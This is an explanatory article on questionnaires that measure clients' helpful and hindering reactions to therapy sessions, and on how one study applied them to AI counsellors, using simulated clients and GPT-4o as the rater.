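# What clients of AI therapy report as helpful or harmful: feeling stuck, feeling worse and discomfort with what the chatbot suggests

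## What a client report is, and who gives it in studies of AI therapy

A client report is a person's own account of how therapy is going for them. Therapists and researchers usually collect it with a short questionnaire, sometimes with an interview. They may ask after one session or at the end of a whole course of therapy. After one session, a client might report relief, a new insight or a sense of being stuck. Psychotherapy researchers call these responses session reactions. They divide them into helpful reactions, which are benefits, and hindering reactions, which are negative experiences such as feeling worse than at the start or uncomfortable with what the therapist suggests.

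Researchers now ask the same questions about conversations with AI counsellors, which are language models that talk with someone about a problem roughly as a therapist would. In some of these studies, a second language model plays the client instead of a person. That same model, given a new instruction, or a third model then fills in the questionnaire. The scores look the same in a results table whether a person or a model produced them.

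### Why therapists ask about single sessions

Therapists often don't know how a session went for the client. In *Session Reactions Scale-3*, which introduced a questionnaire that some AI researchers have since used, Řiháček, Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that clients defer to their therapists and don't always disclose their reactions to therapy. They also give a practical reason for asking clients about those reactions. Many clinics already track symptoms with questionnaires, but a worsening score gives the therapist little idea of what to change, while a client's complaint about a particular suggestion helps identify the problem.

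Clients and therapists also differ over which parts of a session mattered. Timulak (2010), in *Significant events in psychotherapy*, reviewed 41 studies in which clients picked out important moments. Where researchers also asked therapists, the therapists' choices matched the clients' in roughly 30–40% of cases. Therapists tended to choose moments of insight, while clients tended to choose moments when they felt reassured or understood. The unhelpful moments clients named mostly involved disappointment or being misunderstood. Timulak notes that deferential clients may never mention these to the therapist, who then cannot put them right.

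Interviews after the end of therapy show a similar gap. Chui, Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Therapist–client agreement on helpful and wished-for experiences in psychotherapy*, interviewed 18 therapists and clients separately. They agreed moderately on what had helped but little on what they wished had been different. Clients wanted more structure and direction, while therapists had no typical wishes. Experience does not reliably close the gap. In the studies of psychoanalytic therapy with young adults that *We Just Did Not Get on* draws on, the therapists of patients who did not improve had overestimated those patients' capacities and underestimated their difficulties.

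In contrast, *Client and therapist agreement in moment-to-moment helpfulness ratings in psychotherapy* found that clients' and therapists' ratings of a session's helpfulness rose and fell together and did not differ overall. The 16 clients and 10 therapists, all at a training clinic, rated a recent session as they watched a video of it. The sample is small, and the result need not contradict Timulak's, since two people can agree that a stretch of conversation went well and still name different minutes of it as the most helpful. The safer conclusion is that therapists can often follow the general course of a session and still miss what the client took from it.

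A single questionnaire at the end can also miss how much a client's ratings change during a session. *These are the therapist behaviours that are helpful or harmful*, an article from the British Psychological Society, describes research in which clients used a dial to rate a session moment by moment, and their ratings rose and fell a good deal.

### Reactions, the working alliance and symptoms

A client's reaction to a session is easy to confuse with reports of how well the client and therapist work together in general, or of whether the client has become less depressed over time. Ladmanová, Řiháček and Timulak distinguish these in *Client-Identified Impacts of Helpful and Hindering Events in Psychotherapy*. They pooled 17 studies, with 284 clients in all, and included only accounts that clients gave right after a session or shortly afterwards. From these they drew 12 categories of helpful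 effect and eight of hindering effect. One client, for example, said, "I feel a huge sense of relief when I am talking."

The working alliance is how well the client and therapist work together. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* gives the usual definition, from the psychologist Edward Bordin, which has three parts: a shared understanding of the client's goals, agreement on the tasks that lead there, and a bond of trust. The alliance is easy to confuse with session reactions because researchers often measure both at the same time. In *Representation Learning for Interpersonal and Multimodal Behavior Dynamics*, for instance, clients and therapists each filled in a version of the Working Alliance Inventory, the standard questionnaire, after every session. The two ideas also partly overlap, since feeling understood is both a helpful reaction and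 a sign of a good bond.

Symptom change is the difference between two measurements of a person's distress, usually weeks apart.

Session reactions, alliance and outcome can differ widely, as an invented client shows. Nadia has had panic attacks on trains and now avoids them. In week four her counsellor suggests that she ride one stop alone. She leaves the session frightened and uneasy about the plan, so her session reactions are poor. She still trusts the counsellor, wants to travel again and accepts that this takes practice, so the alliance is strong. By week ten she takes the train to work and the attacks are rare. If the counsellor had instead spent each session sympathising and never brought up trains, Nadia would have gone home relieved every week but would still be taking the bus in week ten. The sympathetic counsellor would score better on questionnaires after each session, and the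 one who suggested the train ride would score better on a symptom questionnaire in week ten.

Real patients show a milder version of this. In *No pain, no gain revisited* (2024), researchers followed outpatients at a Dutch clinic, most of whom had mild to moderate depression, anxiety or trauma-related disorders. By the middle of treatment, 69% had had at least one negative experience of therapy. Yet of the 80 patients with complete data, 40 improved to a clinically significant degree, 39 showed no such change and one got significantly worse. After the researchers adjusted for initial distress and demographic differences, positive experiences predicted the outcome but negative ones did not. The questionnaire covered all the therapy up to that point, so the study provides only indirect evidence about reactions to a single session.

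Bad reactions may be harmful, and they don't necessarily show that the treatment is working. The same article describes a pilot study of 50 inpatients with chronic depression, in which those who remembered a temporary worsening during treatment were less likely to recover fully. Timulak found that helpful moments often contained painful feelings, but he cites a client who left therapy after one such moment because it was too hard to bear.

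The statistical links among the three are correspondingly weak. Řiháček and colleagues report that an earlier version of their questionnaire agreed well with other measures of session quality but not with weekly changes in symptoms. They also report that studies relating session reactions to the final outcome of therapy have had mixed results. *Prospective associations between working alliance, basic psychological need satisfaction, and coaching outcome* cites longitudinal research on therapy in which the quality of the early alliance accounted for only 1.8% to 4.7% of the variation in outcome. *Exploring negative experiences in psychotherapy using an NLP approach* notes that some patients who do not improve are still satisfied with their therapy.

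On a post-session questionnaire, "emotional deterioration" means that the client feels worse at the end of the session than at the beginning. Clinicians more often use "deterioration" for a lasting decline, and a high score on the questionnaire is not evidence of that. Patients in *Deterioration in mental health* described lasting decline as part of their daily lives, and did not see it mainly as a reaction to treatment.

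### Cognitive behavioural therapy and automatic thoughts

Many AI counsellors imitate cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy based on the idea that distress comes less from events than from how a person interprets them. A quick, involuntary interpretation is called an automatic thought. It usually lies behind the problem the client first describes, so the counsellor has to draw it out before testing it. *PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who says they ruined a family dinner. Their automatic thought is that they always mess things up and that the family will be disappointed in them. The counsellor asks how strongly the client believes this, then what evidence supports it, and then what evidence counts against it, such as earlier dinners the family may have enjoyed. Together they work out a more balanced thought, perhaps that this dinner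 went wrong but most do not, and the client rates the old belief again to see whether it has weakened. Unlike a purely comforting conversation, this method requires the counsellor to question something the client believes.

### The AI counsellors that researchers compare

The simplest AI counsellor is a general-purpose chatbot instructed to act as one. Lee and colleagues told two such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, that they were highly skilled CBT counsellors, and added directions for greeting the client and closing the session on time. The models were otherwise the same as the ones people use for everyday tasks. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, set up versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and Mixtral in much the same way. All of these models are old by late 2026, so their scores are better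 evidence about this way of setting up a counsellor than about the chatbots now in use. People who type their troubles into an ordinary chatbot are also talking to a general-purpose model, but without the counselling instruction.

Other models get further training on counselling conversations, and what they learn depends on which conversations are used. SmileChat, which Lee and colleagues include as their example of a model tuned for empathy, was trained on some 55,000 Chinese dialogues based on mental-health questions posted online. Those dialogues were not tied to a particular theory of therapy, whereas Camel was trained on about 31,600 English dialogues that follow a CBT plan. Few of the conversations used to train such models are recordings of real therapy, because real sessions are private and hard to obtain. Many are written by language models, so a CBT-trained model may have learned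 another model's version of CBT. However, Lee and colleagues had three mental health professionals check a sample of their own synthetic dialogues, and the professionals rated them highly.

Companies market mental health apps and services in which conversation is one part, alongside things like exercises, reminders and rules for emergencies. A person's reaction to such a product is a reaction to all of its parts. Outside researchers usually cannot see how the company instructs or trains the system, and the company may change it between studies. People do answer questions about their relationship with such software when researchers ask. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* cites a study of a self-guided app in which users' alliance ratings rose over the course of the programme and were comparable to ratings of human therapists.

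Marketed products, empathy-tuned models and CBT-trained models are all purpose-built counselling models in the broad sense, but they have little else in common. A result for one does not carry over to the others.

### Who fills in the questionnaire

The obvious source of a client report is a human client, who has the conversation and then answers questions about it. The answers can mislead because people forget and may be polite, although nobody has yet settled whether they are as polite about a chatbot as about a therapist. But a human client took part in the session and had feelings about it that they could report or hide.

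Wang and colleagues used a simulated client instead of a person. They gave a language model a psychological profile extracted from the transcript of a real counselling session. The profile covered the client's problem and reasons for coming, the symptoms they showed, and traits such as resistance towards the therapist. The model then played this client in a new conversation with an AI counsellor. Afterwards the researchers gave it the conversation, the main parts of the profile and the items of five standard questionnaires, which it answered in the client's role. They chose a simulation partly because it is ethically doubtful to ask people to act distressed repeatedly in front of a counsellor that might say something harmful. A human actor also varies from one day to the next, which makes it hard to compare several counsellors fairly. Wang and colleagues say that the simulation is imperfect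 and that they do not advocate using language models as therapists.

A rating by a model is further removed from the client's own report. Lee and colleagues also used a simulated client for the conversation, but they had GPT-4o complete the questionnaire instead of that client. They gave it the transcript, assigned it the role of expert evaluator, and told it to infer from the conversation alone how the client was likely to feel at the end. This is roughly the position of a therapist, and researchers began asking clients because therapists had trouble reading them. One of the characters that Lee and colleagues wrote for their simulated clients illustrates the difficulty. The "over-compliant" client agrees with everything and withholds what they really feel, and if they do this well, the transcript contains little evidence of their feelings.

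The papers' terms do not show these differences. Ladmanová and colleagues use "client-reported" for impacts that people described. Wang and colleagues call their method "client-centered", though every client who answers is a language model. Lee and colleagues use the heading "Client-Reported Satisfaction" for scores given by a model rater. They report that GPT-4o caused less discomfort than the counselling models but was not more helpful overall. Both findings rest on GPT-4o's inferences about clients that GPT-4o had played.

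## The questionnaire behind stuckness, worsening and discomfort

Lee and colleagues' discomfort score comes from one statement in the Session Reactions Scale-3-Brief (SRS-3-B). Řiháček and colleagues wrote this questionnaire for clients of human therapists and published their article online in 2023 and in a journal issue in 2024. After a session, the client reads 14 statements and rates how well each fits, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Ten describe benefits, though one is ambiguous. The other four describe hindering reactions: therapeutic stuckness (feeling blocked or unable to progress), emotional deterioration (feeling worse than at the start), intervention discomfort (feeling uncomfortable doing what the therapist suggests) and guidance deficit (feeling a lack of direction). How much we can infer from one of these scores depends on the statement's wording and how real clients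 tend to answer it.

### From Elliott's classification to a new scale

The scale derives from work that the psychotherapy researcher Robert Elliott published in 1985. Elliott took moments that stood out in brief counselling interviews and classified them by their immediate effect on the client. The effects fell into two domains, helpful and hindering, and all the later questionnaires use the same division.

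In 1994 Elliott and Wexler turned the classification into a 16-item questionnaire, the Session Impacts Scale. Five items concerned progress on the client's problems, such as a new insight, five concerned the relationship with the therapist, and six were hindering. *The Italian validation of the Session Impacts Scale* (Rocco, Antonelli and Salcuni, 2018) tested a translation. One of its hindering items combined two nearly opposite complaints, too much pressure from the psychologist and too little direction, so a therapist could not tell from a high score whether to push less or lead more. The SRS-3-B has separate statements for discomfort with suggestions and lack of guidance.

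Clients seldom agreed with the hindering items. In the Italian study, 233 students at a free university counselling service in Padua filled in the scale after about 500 sessions. Their hindering scores averaged 1.33 out of 5, and the item about pressure and direction averaged 1.27. The students knew that their counsellors would not see the answers, so fear of offending the counsellor is not an obvious explanation. Rocco and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data cannot decide between: the sessions may have had few bad effects, people may avoid negative statements when they fill in forms, or students who badly needed help may have denied the negative side of counselling at the start.

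In 1996 Reeker and colleagues expanded the scale to 22 items, eight of them hindering, and called it the Revised Session Reactions Scale. They preferred "reactions" because "impacts" made the client sound like a passive object of treatment. A typical item was three or four lines long, a lot to read after every session.

Řiháček and colleagues started from this version, checked it against two reviews that had pooled interview studies of clients, and added missing reactions, such as having learned new skills or being unwilling to disclose something. They added two more, emotional arousal and a sense of progress, from 102 free-text comments by 47 clients of emotion-focused therapy. They also split old items that mixed different experiences, then shortened nearly every item. The item on distress, for instance, became one statement about feeling worse and another about being more bothered by one's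 thoughts, feelings or memories.

### How pressure became discomfort

The 1996 scale had an item headed "Pressured or controlled", for clients who felt too much pressure to confront something or to change, felt "controlled or manipulated by my therapist", or felt pushed into doing something they didn't want to do. Řiháček and colleagues replaced it with "I feel uncomfortable doing what my therapist is suggesting for me to do." Many of the hindering items had received very low scores in earlier studies, and the team wanted wording less likely to put clients off answering.

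The new statement is easier to agree with, but it also means something different. To agree with the old item, a client had to accuse the therapist of something. The new one describes the client's own feeling about a task and leaves the reason open. Nadia, the invented client who was frightened by the idea of riding a train for one stop, might well give the new statement a 4. She would probably have given the old one a 1, since she trusted her counsellor and agreed with the plan. Another invented client, a man whose counsellor keeps pressing him to phone his estranged father after he has twice refused, might give both versions a 4. He and Nadia would then have the same score on the SRS-3-B item, despite very different scores on the old one.

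Low scores are ambiguous too. The form has no "not applicable" option, so a client who felt no discomfort because the counsellor suggested nothing will presumably circle 1. Řiháček and colleagues make a similar point about the statement on feeling more hopeful about another person, where "not at all" may be fine if the session never discussed anyone else.

It is hard to tell whether the softer wording achieved its purpose. American clients later gave the discomfort statement an average rating of 1.73 and the lack-of-guidance statement 1.51, both higher than the combined item's average of 1.27 in Padua. But the two groups differed in country, language, age and type of therapy, and the Americans were often recalling a session from weeks before.

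### The three studies

Řiháček and colleagues first tested a long version, with 32 rated statements, on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of 1,759 people who responded, 1,531 finished and passed the attention checks. The team then found that many of these had rushed or answered carelessly, and kept only 242. They treated similar scores on helpful and hindering statements as one sign of carelessness, because clients in an older dataset had tended to score high on one kind and low on the other. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it may also have removed some honest clients who felt both helped and upset by a session. Even so, helpful and hindering scores were almost unrelated among the 242 who remained (a correlation of −.08).

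In the second study the team shortened the scale. They asked 111 therapists how important it would be to have clients' answers to each statement after every session. Separately, 11 psychologists who had been both therapists and clients, six of them co-authors of the article, sorted the statements by meaning. The sorting produced 11 clusters, and the team kept at least one statement from each of 10 clusters. They also considered how each statement correlated with other questionnaires and whether clients would answer it frankly, and they drew on their own clinical experience. They acknowledge that the choice was partly a matter of judgement. Two statements in the brief version are new ones that merge old ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the long version.

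Shortening the scale removed a much larger share of the hindering statements than of the helpful ones. The long version started with 14 hindering statements, and the brief one has four. The brief version dropped separate statements about feeling misunderstood, feeling distracted and being unwilling to disclose things to the therapist. Řiháček and colleagues call this emphasis on helpful reactions a possible limitation and recommend the long version to anyone who wants a detailed picture of negative reactions. Researchers looking for harm from AI counsellors seem to fit that description, but Lee and colleagues used the brief version.

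The third study tested the brief version on 265 new clients, 18 from social media and the rest from a paid online panel. They also filled in the Individual Therapy Process Questionnaire, a longer form about what happened in the latest session. The table gives their average rating of each SRS-3-B statement and two measures of how closely the answers followed their overall view of the session.

| Statement, in brief | Type | Average (1–5) | Loading on overall evaluation | Correlation with in-session benefit |
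|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised something new about oneself or others | Helpful | 3.12 | .55 | .56 |
| Feels understood, supported or reassured | Helpful | 4.03 | .69 | .55 |
| Feels more distanced from certain feelings, thoughts or memories | Ambiguous | 2.42 | .16 | .16 |
| Feels more empowered, hopeful or positive about oneself | Helpful | 3.27 | .81 | .69 |
| Feels more positive or hopeful about another person | Helpful | 3.08 | .67 | .58 |
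| Is clearer about problems or goals | Helpful | 3.57 | .79 | .67 |
| Has better skills or new ways to cope | Helpful | 3.45 | .78 | .65 |
| Feels personally invested in the work of therapy | Helpful | 3.77 | .73 | .61 |
| Feels relieved or less burdened | Helpful | 3.21 | .79 | .71 |
| Accepts oneself or one's situation more | Helpful | 3.63 | .74 | .67 |
| Feels stuck, blocked or unable to progress | Hindering | 1.96 | −.68 | −.42 |
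| Feels uncomfortable with what the therapist suggests | Hindering | 1.73 | −.39 | −.25 |
| Feels worse than at the start | Hindering | 1.34 | −.69 | −.38 |
| Feels a lack of direction or guidance | Hindering | 1.51 | −.67 | −.45 |

Clients can describe any other reaction in a fifteenth, open question. NovoPsych's *Session Reactions Scale* (2023), a version of the form for an online assessment service, also tells clients that not every statement will get a high or a low rating, because sessions differ.

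Stuckness was the most common of the four complaints, and feeling worse was the least common. For every hindering statement except stuckness, at least half of the clients answered "not at all". All of these clients were still in therapy, so the sample left out anyone who had quit after a bad first session. Only 3.4% had attended just one session. The averages give a rough picture of how people in continuing therapy answer, but Řiháček and colleagues have not yet established norms or warning levels.

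### Discomfort and the overall view of a session

The loadings in the table come from factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why people's answers rise and fall together. One such quantity might be how good the client thought the session was overall. The answers to a statement follow that quantity closely if the statement's loading is near 1 and have little to do with it if the loading is near zero. If the loading is negative, the answers go down as the overall evaluation goes up. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in the answers that is associated with the overall evaluation.

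Stuckness has a loading of −.68, so the overall evaluation accounts for about 46% of the variation in those answers. Feeling worse and lacking guidance have nearly the same loadings. Discomfort has a loading of −.39, so the overall evaluation accounts for only 15% of its variation. Knowing that a client disliked a session is therefore a fair basis for guessing that they felt stuck, but a much weaker one for guessing whether the therapist's suggestions made them uncomfortable.

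Results from the other questionnaire are similar. Its scale of in-session benefit covers things like understanding a problem better and feeling more able to cope. Discomfort correlated at −.25 with that scale, compared with −.42 for stuckness and −.45 for lack of guidance. Discomfort was also the hindering reaction least related to the working alliance (−.26, compared with −.37 to −.45 for the others). With 265 clients, each of these correlations is uncertain by roughly .10 in either direction, so the difference between discomfort and feeling worse on in-session benefit (−.25 against −.38) is less certain than the difference between discomfort and stuckness.

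The discomfort statement may have weak links because it covers quite different situations. Some clients who agree with it may have a pushy or careless therapist, while others face a reasonable task that scares them. This explanation remains a guess, because Řiháček and colleagues did not ask these clients what the uncomfortable suggestion had been. Low scores are a less likely reason. Answers that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly with anything, but the ratings for feeling worse were lower and varied less than those for discomfort, and they still had the stronger links.

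Clients who felt uncomfortable also tended to have other complaints. In a factor analysis that extracted two underlying factors, one for helpful and one for hindering reactions, discomfort loaded on the hindering factor at .70, almost the same as stuckness at .71. But uncomfortable clients did not rate the session's benefits as low as clients who felt stuck or without direction did. Feeling worse, by contrast, correlated above .70 with both feeling stuck and lacking guidance.

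Most answers on such forms reflect a good deal of general approval or disapproval. In *Evaluation and description in measures of psychotherapy session impact on clients*, Stiles, Reynolds and colleagues analysed 218 clients' ratings of 2,414 sessions on the older Session Impacts Scale. The clients' scores for understanding, problem solving and the relationship all correlated highly with how deep or how smooth they judged the session to be. Similarly, clients who reported more benefits on the SRS-3-B usually reported fewer bad reactions (a correlation of −.52 between the two factors), although the two had been almost unrelated on the long version. The discomfort statement reflects general approval or disapproval less than the statements around it do, so it is more informative about one particular reaction but a poor substitute for asking whether the session helped.

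### The statement about distance

The item "I feel more distanced from certain feelings, thoughts, or memories" fits neither group well. It loaded .47 on the helpful factor and .38 on the hindering one. It was nearly unrelated to the overall evaluation and to every scale of the other questionnaire. In the long version, it had loaded only on the hindering factor.

Řiháček and colleagues think that clients read the statement about distance in two ways. A person may feel distant from a painful memory because they are avoiding it. Some therapies also create distance by teaching people to notice a thought such as "I am a failure" without taking it as a fact. The team doubted that clients could usually tell the two apart, so they kept the statement unchanged and left therapists to interpret the answer.

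They kept the item on distance, although by the usual statistical standards they should have dropped it, because they wanted each statement to give the therapist distinct information, even if that made the scale somewhat less consistent. They also had evidence that the reaction matters. In *The structure and dynamics of client session reactions*, Řiháček, Elliott and colleagues (2024) combined three samples of clients and modelled how reactions to one session were related to reactions to the next. Distance was one of the most central reactions in that network and tended to precede helpful ones, including relief.

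NovoPsych counts the statement as helpful, so a client who left the session avoiding a memory would get a higher helpful score. The effect on the average is small because the helpful group has ten statements, and it disappears if researchers report each statement separately. That is one of three ways of scoring that Řiháček and colleagues recommend on their website. The other two are to calculate separate helpful and hindering scores, or to reverse the hindering answers and produce one total.

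Scoring each statement separately has a weakness. Each reaction has only one statement, so researchers can't compare answers to similar statements to see whether a client misread one or circled a number carelessly. Řiháček and colleagues accepted this so that the form would take under two minutes.

### Gaps in the evidence, and later tests

All the clients in the original studies answered online, and the researchers could not confirm that they were in therapy. Řiháček and colleagues advise against using Mechanical Turk for this kind of study after their experience with the first sample. Their third sample needed much less cleaning. After excluding people who were ineligible or failed an attention check, they removed only three panel members for suspicious patterns of answers and 36 for answering too fast.

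Timing is a more serious problem for a questionnaire about immediate reactions. Clients could take part up to four weeks after their latest session, and in the third study more than half were recalling a session from more than a week earlier. One statement begins "Now I feel worse than when I started the session", which doesn't suit a session three weeks ago. On their website, the developers recommend giving the scale straight after the session or at least on the same day. They also say that clients tend to be more critical when the therapist is not there, so answering online may have made these clients franker than they would have been in a clinic.

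A later study, *Monitoring session reactions in psychotherapy practice*, tested translations of the scale in another online survey, with 231 Czech and 235 Slovak respondents. The statements were distinct enough from one another to be worth keeping, and they correlated with other measures roughly as expected. The model that best fit the answers had one general factor underlying all the statements, plus narrower factors for particular groups of them. Each statement was related to these factors about equally strongly in Czech, Slovak and English, which supports using the scale in all three languages to study how reactions go together. A stricter test would be needed to show that a score of 2 for discomfort means the same in Czech as in English.

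No published study seems to have tested whether SRS-3-B scores predict the outcome of therapy. The Czech and Slovak study assessed the scale's structure, consistency and agreement with other measures, but Řiháček and colleagues had no outcome data and listed this test as the first task for future research. Results for the older versions are mixed; of four studies, two found no strong connection between clients' reactions and the final result, one found that reactions predicted it, and one found that they predicted whether clients stayed in treatment.

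DeePsy, a Czech system that therapists use to track their clients' progress, may already be collecting the data for a proper test. *Measuring session reactions* (Hubatka, 2024) described plans to analyse SRS-3-B answers from DeePsy, but the analysis would cover how reactions influence one another from session to session, not whether clients recover.

### Two questionnaires that cover other ground

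The SRS-3-B is easy to confuse with the Session Rating Scale, an older and simpler questionnaire also abbreviated to SRS. *Session Rating Scale (SRS V.3.0)* (Miller, Duncan and Johnson, 2002) is a one-page form on which the client marks a point on each of four lines. The lines concern the relationship, the goals and topics of the session, the therapist's approach, and the session overall. One end of the relationship line means that the client felt heard, understood and respected, and the other end means that the client did not.

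The Session Rating Scale mainly measures the working alliance. *Measuring Alliance and Symptom Severity in Psychotherapy Transcripts Using Bert Topic Modeling* uses it for that purpose and cites correlations of .57 to .65 with the Working Alliance Inventory. The scale has no line for feeling worse or for discomfort with a suggestion. A client might mark the approach line low because they dreaded the homework or because they found the therapist long-winded. A high mark on the Session Rating Scale is always favourable, whereas a high score on a hindering statement of the SRS-3-B is not. An "SRS" score in an article on AI counselling could come from either questionnaire, so it is worth checking which one the researchers used.

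Unlike either form, the Negative Effects Questionnaire, which the psychologist Alexander Rozental and colleagues published in 2016, covers harm that builds up over a whole course of treatment. Its 32 items include new or worse symptoms, poor treatment, dependence on the therapy, fear of stigma, hopelessness and a sense of failure. Respondents say how badly each effect affected them and whether they blame the treatment or something else. A client who finds every conversation soothing but gradually stops being able to cope without one could use this questionnaire to report dependence, even after giving excellent SRS-3-B ratings for every session.

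## Simulated sessions: a trained CBT model against general-purpose chatbots

Lee and colleagues used the SRS-3-B to compare their own counselling model, STEPPER, with two general-purpose chatbots and four other counselling models. They used GPT-4o to simulate the clients and to estimate the clients' answers from the transcripts, so none of the ratings came from people. By these estimates, the simulated clients felt less discomfort with GPT-4o's suggestions than with those of the final version of STEPPER (1.48 against 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 5), but they felt more stuck with GPT-4o (2.49 against 1.91) and less helped (3.29 against 3.68).

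### How STEPPER works

Lee and colleagues saw two weaknesses in the dialogues used to train earlier CBT models. Many of the dialogues confused the problem a client describes with the automatic thought behind it. They also tended to give the counsellor a general strategy without the steps for carrying it out. Lee and colleagues therefore created a new set of training dialogues, PSY-STEP, that specifies both the thought and the steps.

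The simulated clients were based on short descriptions of invented people, to which crowd workers had attached negative thoughts such as "No one really cares about me." A language model expanded each thought into a surface problem, a situation that triggers it and one or more automatic thoughts. In this example, the client is discouraged because people don't come to their parties. The automatic thoughts are that no one wants to spend time with them and that people must find them boring.

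GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote most of the dialogues, each in two stages. In the diagnostic stage, the counsellor asks every client about the problem, then the situation that sets it off, then the thoughts that come with it. For the intervention stage, the model chooses from 12 CBT strategies to suit the client and writes an ordered list of five to seven actions. With a client who is afraid to ride a bicycle again after a crash, for example, the counsellor restates the fear, asks how likely another crash is, talks through good and bad rides the client might have, and then looks for ways the client could cope with another crash. The counsellor can repeat an action if the client's answer leaves it unfinished, but can't skip one.

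GPT-4o then scored the dialogues on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of a therapist's CBT skills that rates each skill from 0 to 6. The team removed any dialogue that scored 4 or below on any skill, or in which the counsellor left out actions or took them in the wrong order. They kept about two-thirds of the dialogues, or 6,425, each with about 18 exchanges. The three professionals who checked a sample gave average scores of 4.83 to 4.96 out of 5 on six criteria.

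The full example dialogue in the article is less convincing. The client is an artist who is afraid to share her work online, and the written plan addresses that fear, but the whole session is about her embarrassment at swimming practice. This may be an error in compiling the appendix. If it isn't, the filter failed to remove a dialogue that obviously didn't match its plan.

STEPPER is a small open model, the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with extra training on these dialogues. One trained component reads the diagnostic conversation and writes the plan. Another conducts the conversation. Before each reply, it checks whether the client's last answer completes the current action or whether it should try again.

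The final version, called tuned STEPPER here, also went through preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. STEPPER talked with clients simulated by GPT-4o and produced ten possible replies at each turn. GPT-4o also scored these replies for empathy, clarity and fit with the planned action. The best reply continued the conversation, and the two best and two worst were used to make the training pairs. Lee and colleagues collected 26,576 pairs of replies this way, and another 6,136 pairs of plans. Three people judged 100 of these choices, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o on about 80% of them. Tuning therefore moved STEPPER towards replies that GPT-4o scores as empathetic, and GPT-4o was also the rater in the final test.

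### Setting up the test

For the test, GPT-4o played clients from 324 profiles that the team had kept out of the training data. Each client behaved in one of eight ways, which fell into three groups. Withdrawn clients were hesitant, guarded or avoidant. Engaged clients were open to counselling. Resistant clients were defensive or sceptical, but the group also included over-compliant clients, who agree with everything, and overwhelmed ones, who are too upset to speak coherently.

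A session could last up to 20 turns, but the client could leave earlier if they had lost interest or had got enough from the conversation. Simulated clients were instructed to keep their automatic thoughts hidden early in the session. This is fairly realistic, as few people start therapy with these thoughts already worked out. But it favours STEPPER, which was trained to draw out hidden thoughts from clients built in the same way.

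The two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, received only a short instruction with no plan or list of strategies. A longer instruction that set out the two stages might have raised their scores considerably. The test therefore compares a trained model with lightly instructed ones, and is weak evidence of how well a general-purpose model could do CBT with good instructions.

LLAMA-PSYCH8K and CAMEL are a fairer comparison because Lee and colleagues built both from the same Llama model as STEPPER, so any difference comes from the training. They trained LLAMA-PSYCH8K on about 8,200 dialogues based on counselling records, and CAMEL on the larger set of synthetic CBT dialogues.

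SMILECHAT and CBT-LLM were at a disadvantage. Both are Chinese-language models, so the team had to machine-translate every message in both directions. CBT-LLM was also trained on single questions and answers, which prepared it poorly for long conversations.

After each session, GPT-4o gave every statement a whole-number score and a brief reason. These scores are estimates and may not match what people would say. Lee and colleagues call the questionnaire the "Session Rating Scale", the name of the older four-line form, but its 14 statements are those of the SRS-3-B.

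### Lower discomfort, more stuckness

The table shows the average scores. A high score is good in the column for helpful reactions and bad in all the others.

| Counsellor | Helpful reactions | Hindering reactions | Therapeutic stuckness | Intervention discomfort | Emotional deterioration | Guidance deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.29 | 1.86 | 2.49 | 1.48 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.16 | 2.13 | 2.83 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.11 |
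| SMILECHAT | 2.99 | 2.30 | 2.74 | 2.22 | 1.94 | 2.29 |
| LLAMA-PSYCH8K | 3.41 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 2.03 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| CAMEL | 3.33 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 2.05 | 1.57 | 1.81 |
| STEPPER before tuning | 3.66 | 1.72 | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.64 |
| Tuned STEPPER | 3.68 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 1.44 | 1.58 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models cause less discomfort but are not more helpful. Both general-purpose models have clearly lower discomfort scores than the older CBT models, though only GPT-4o scores clearly lower than tuned STEPPER. Gemini's discomfort score is just 0.04 lower than tuned STEPPER's, and its stuckness score is the highest in the table.

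The article gives no confidence intervals for these scores, but we can roughly estimate the margin of error. Suppose the discomfort scores GPT-4o assigned varied as much between sessions as the answers of the real clients in the third study by Řiháček and colleagues, where the standard deviation was 1.04. With 324 sessions for each counsellor, chance could then shift the difference between two counsellors by about 0.16 in either direction. As a counsellor, GPT-4o's lead of 0.23 over tuned STEPPER would be outside that margin, and Gemini's lead of 0.04 would be well inside it. The true margin may be narrower, because the counsellors faced the same set of clients and a model's scores may vary less than people's. This estimate doesn't cover any systematic error in how GPT-4o judges discomfort, which more sessions wouldn't reduce.

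Discomfort has a large effect on GPT-4o's overall hindering score, which is about the same as LLAMA-PSYCH8K's and slightly better than CAMEL's. The other three hindering statements average 2.00 for GPT-4o, 1.86 for CAMEL, 1.78 for LLAMA-PSYCH8K and 1.64 for tuned STEPPER. GPT-4o and the older CBT models were estimated to leave clients with different kinds of bad reactions, which their similar published averages don't show.

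Among the helpful reactions, GPT-4o's simulated clients typically felt well understood but didn't learn very much. GPT-4o scored 4.72 for making the client feel understood, supported or reassured, almost the same as tuned STEPPER (4.78) and higher than CAMEL (4.51). The gap with tuned STEPPER was much wider for realising something new, where GPT-4o scored 2.98 and tuned STEPPER 3.83. For relief, GPT-4o scored 3.00 and tuned STEPPER 3.30.

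GPT-4o's ratings of the counsellors' CBT skills show a similar contrast. It gave itself 5.63 out of 6 for interpersonal skill, slightly less than tuned STEPPER's 5.85. For choosing and applying a CBT strategy, it gave itself 2.58 and tuned STEPPER 4.75. On a scale the team added for covering the client's automatic thoughts, it gave itself 2.49 and tuned STEPPER 5.22. In an example from the article, a client worries that a friend now thinks badly of them, and the general-purpose model acknowledges the distress and remarks that the client must value the friendship. With a similar client, STEPPER asks what being a "bad friend" means to them.

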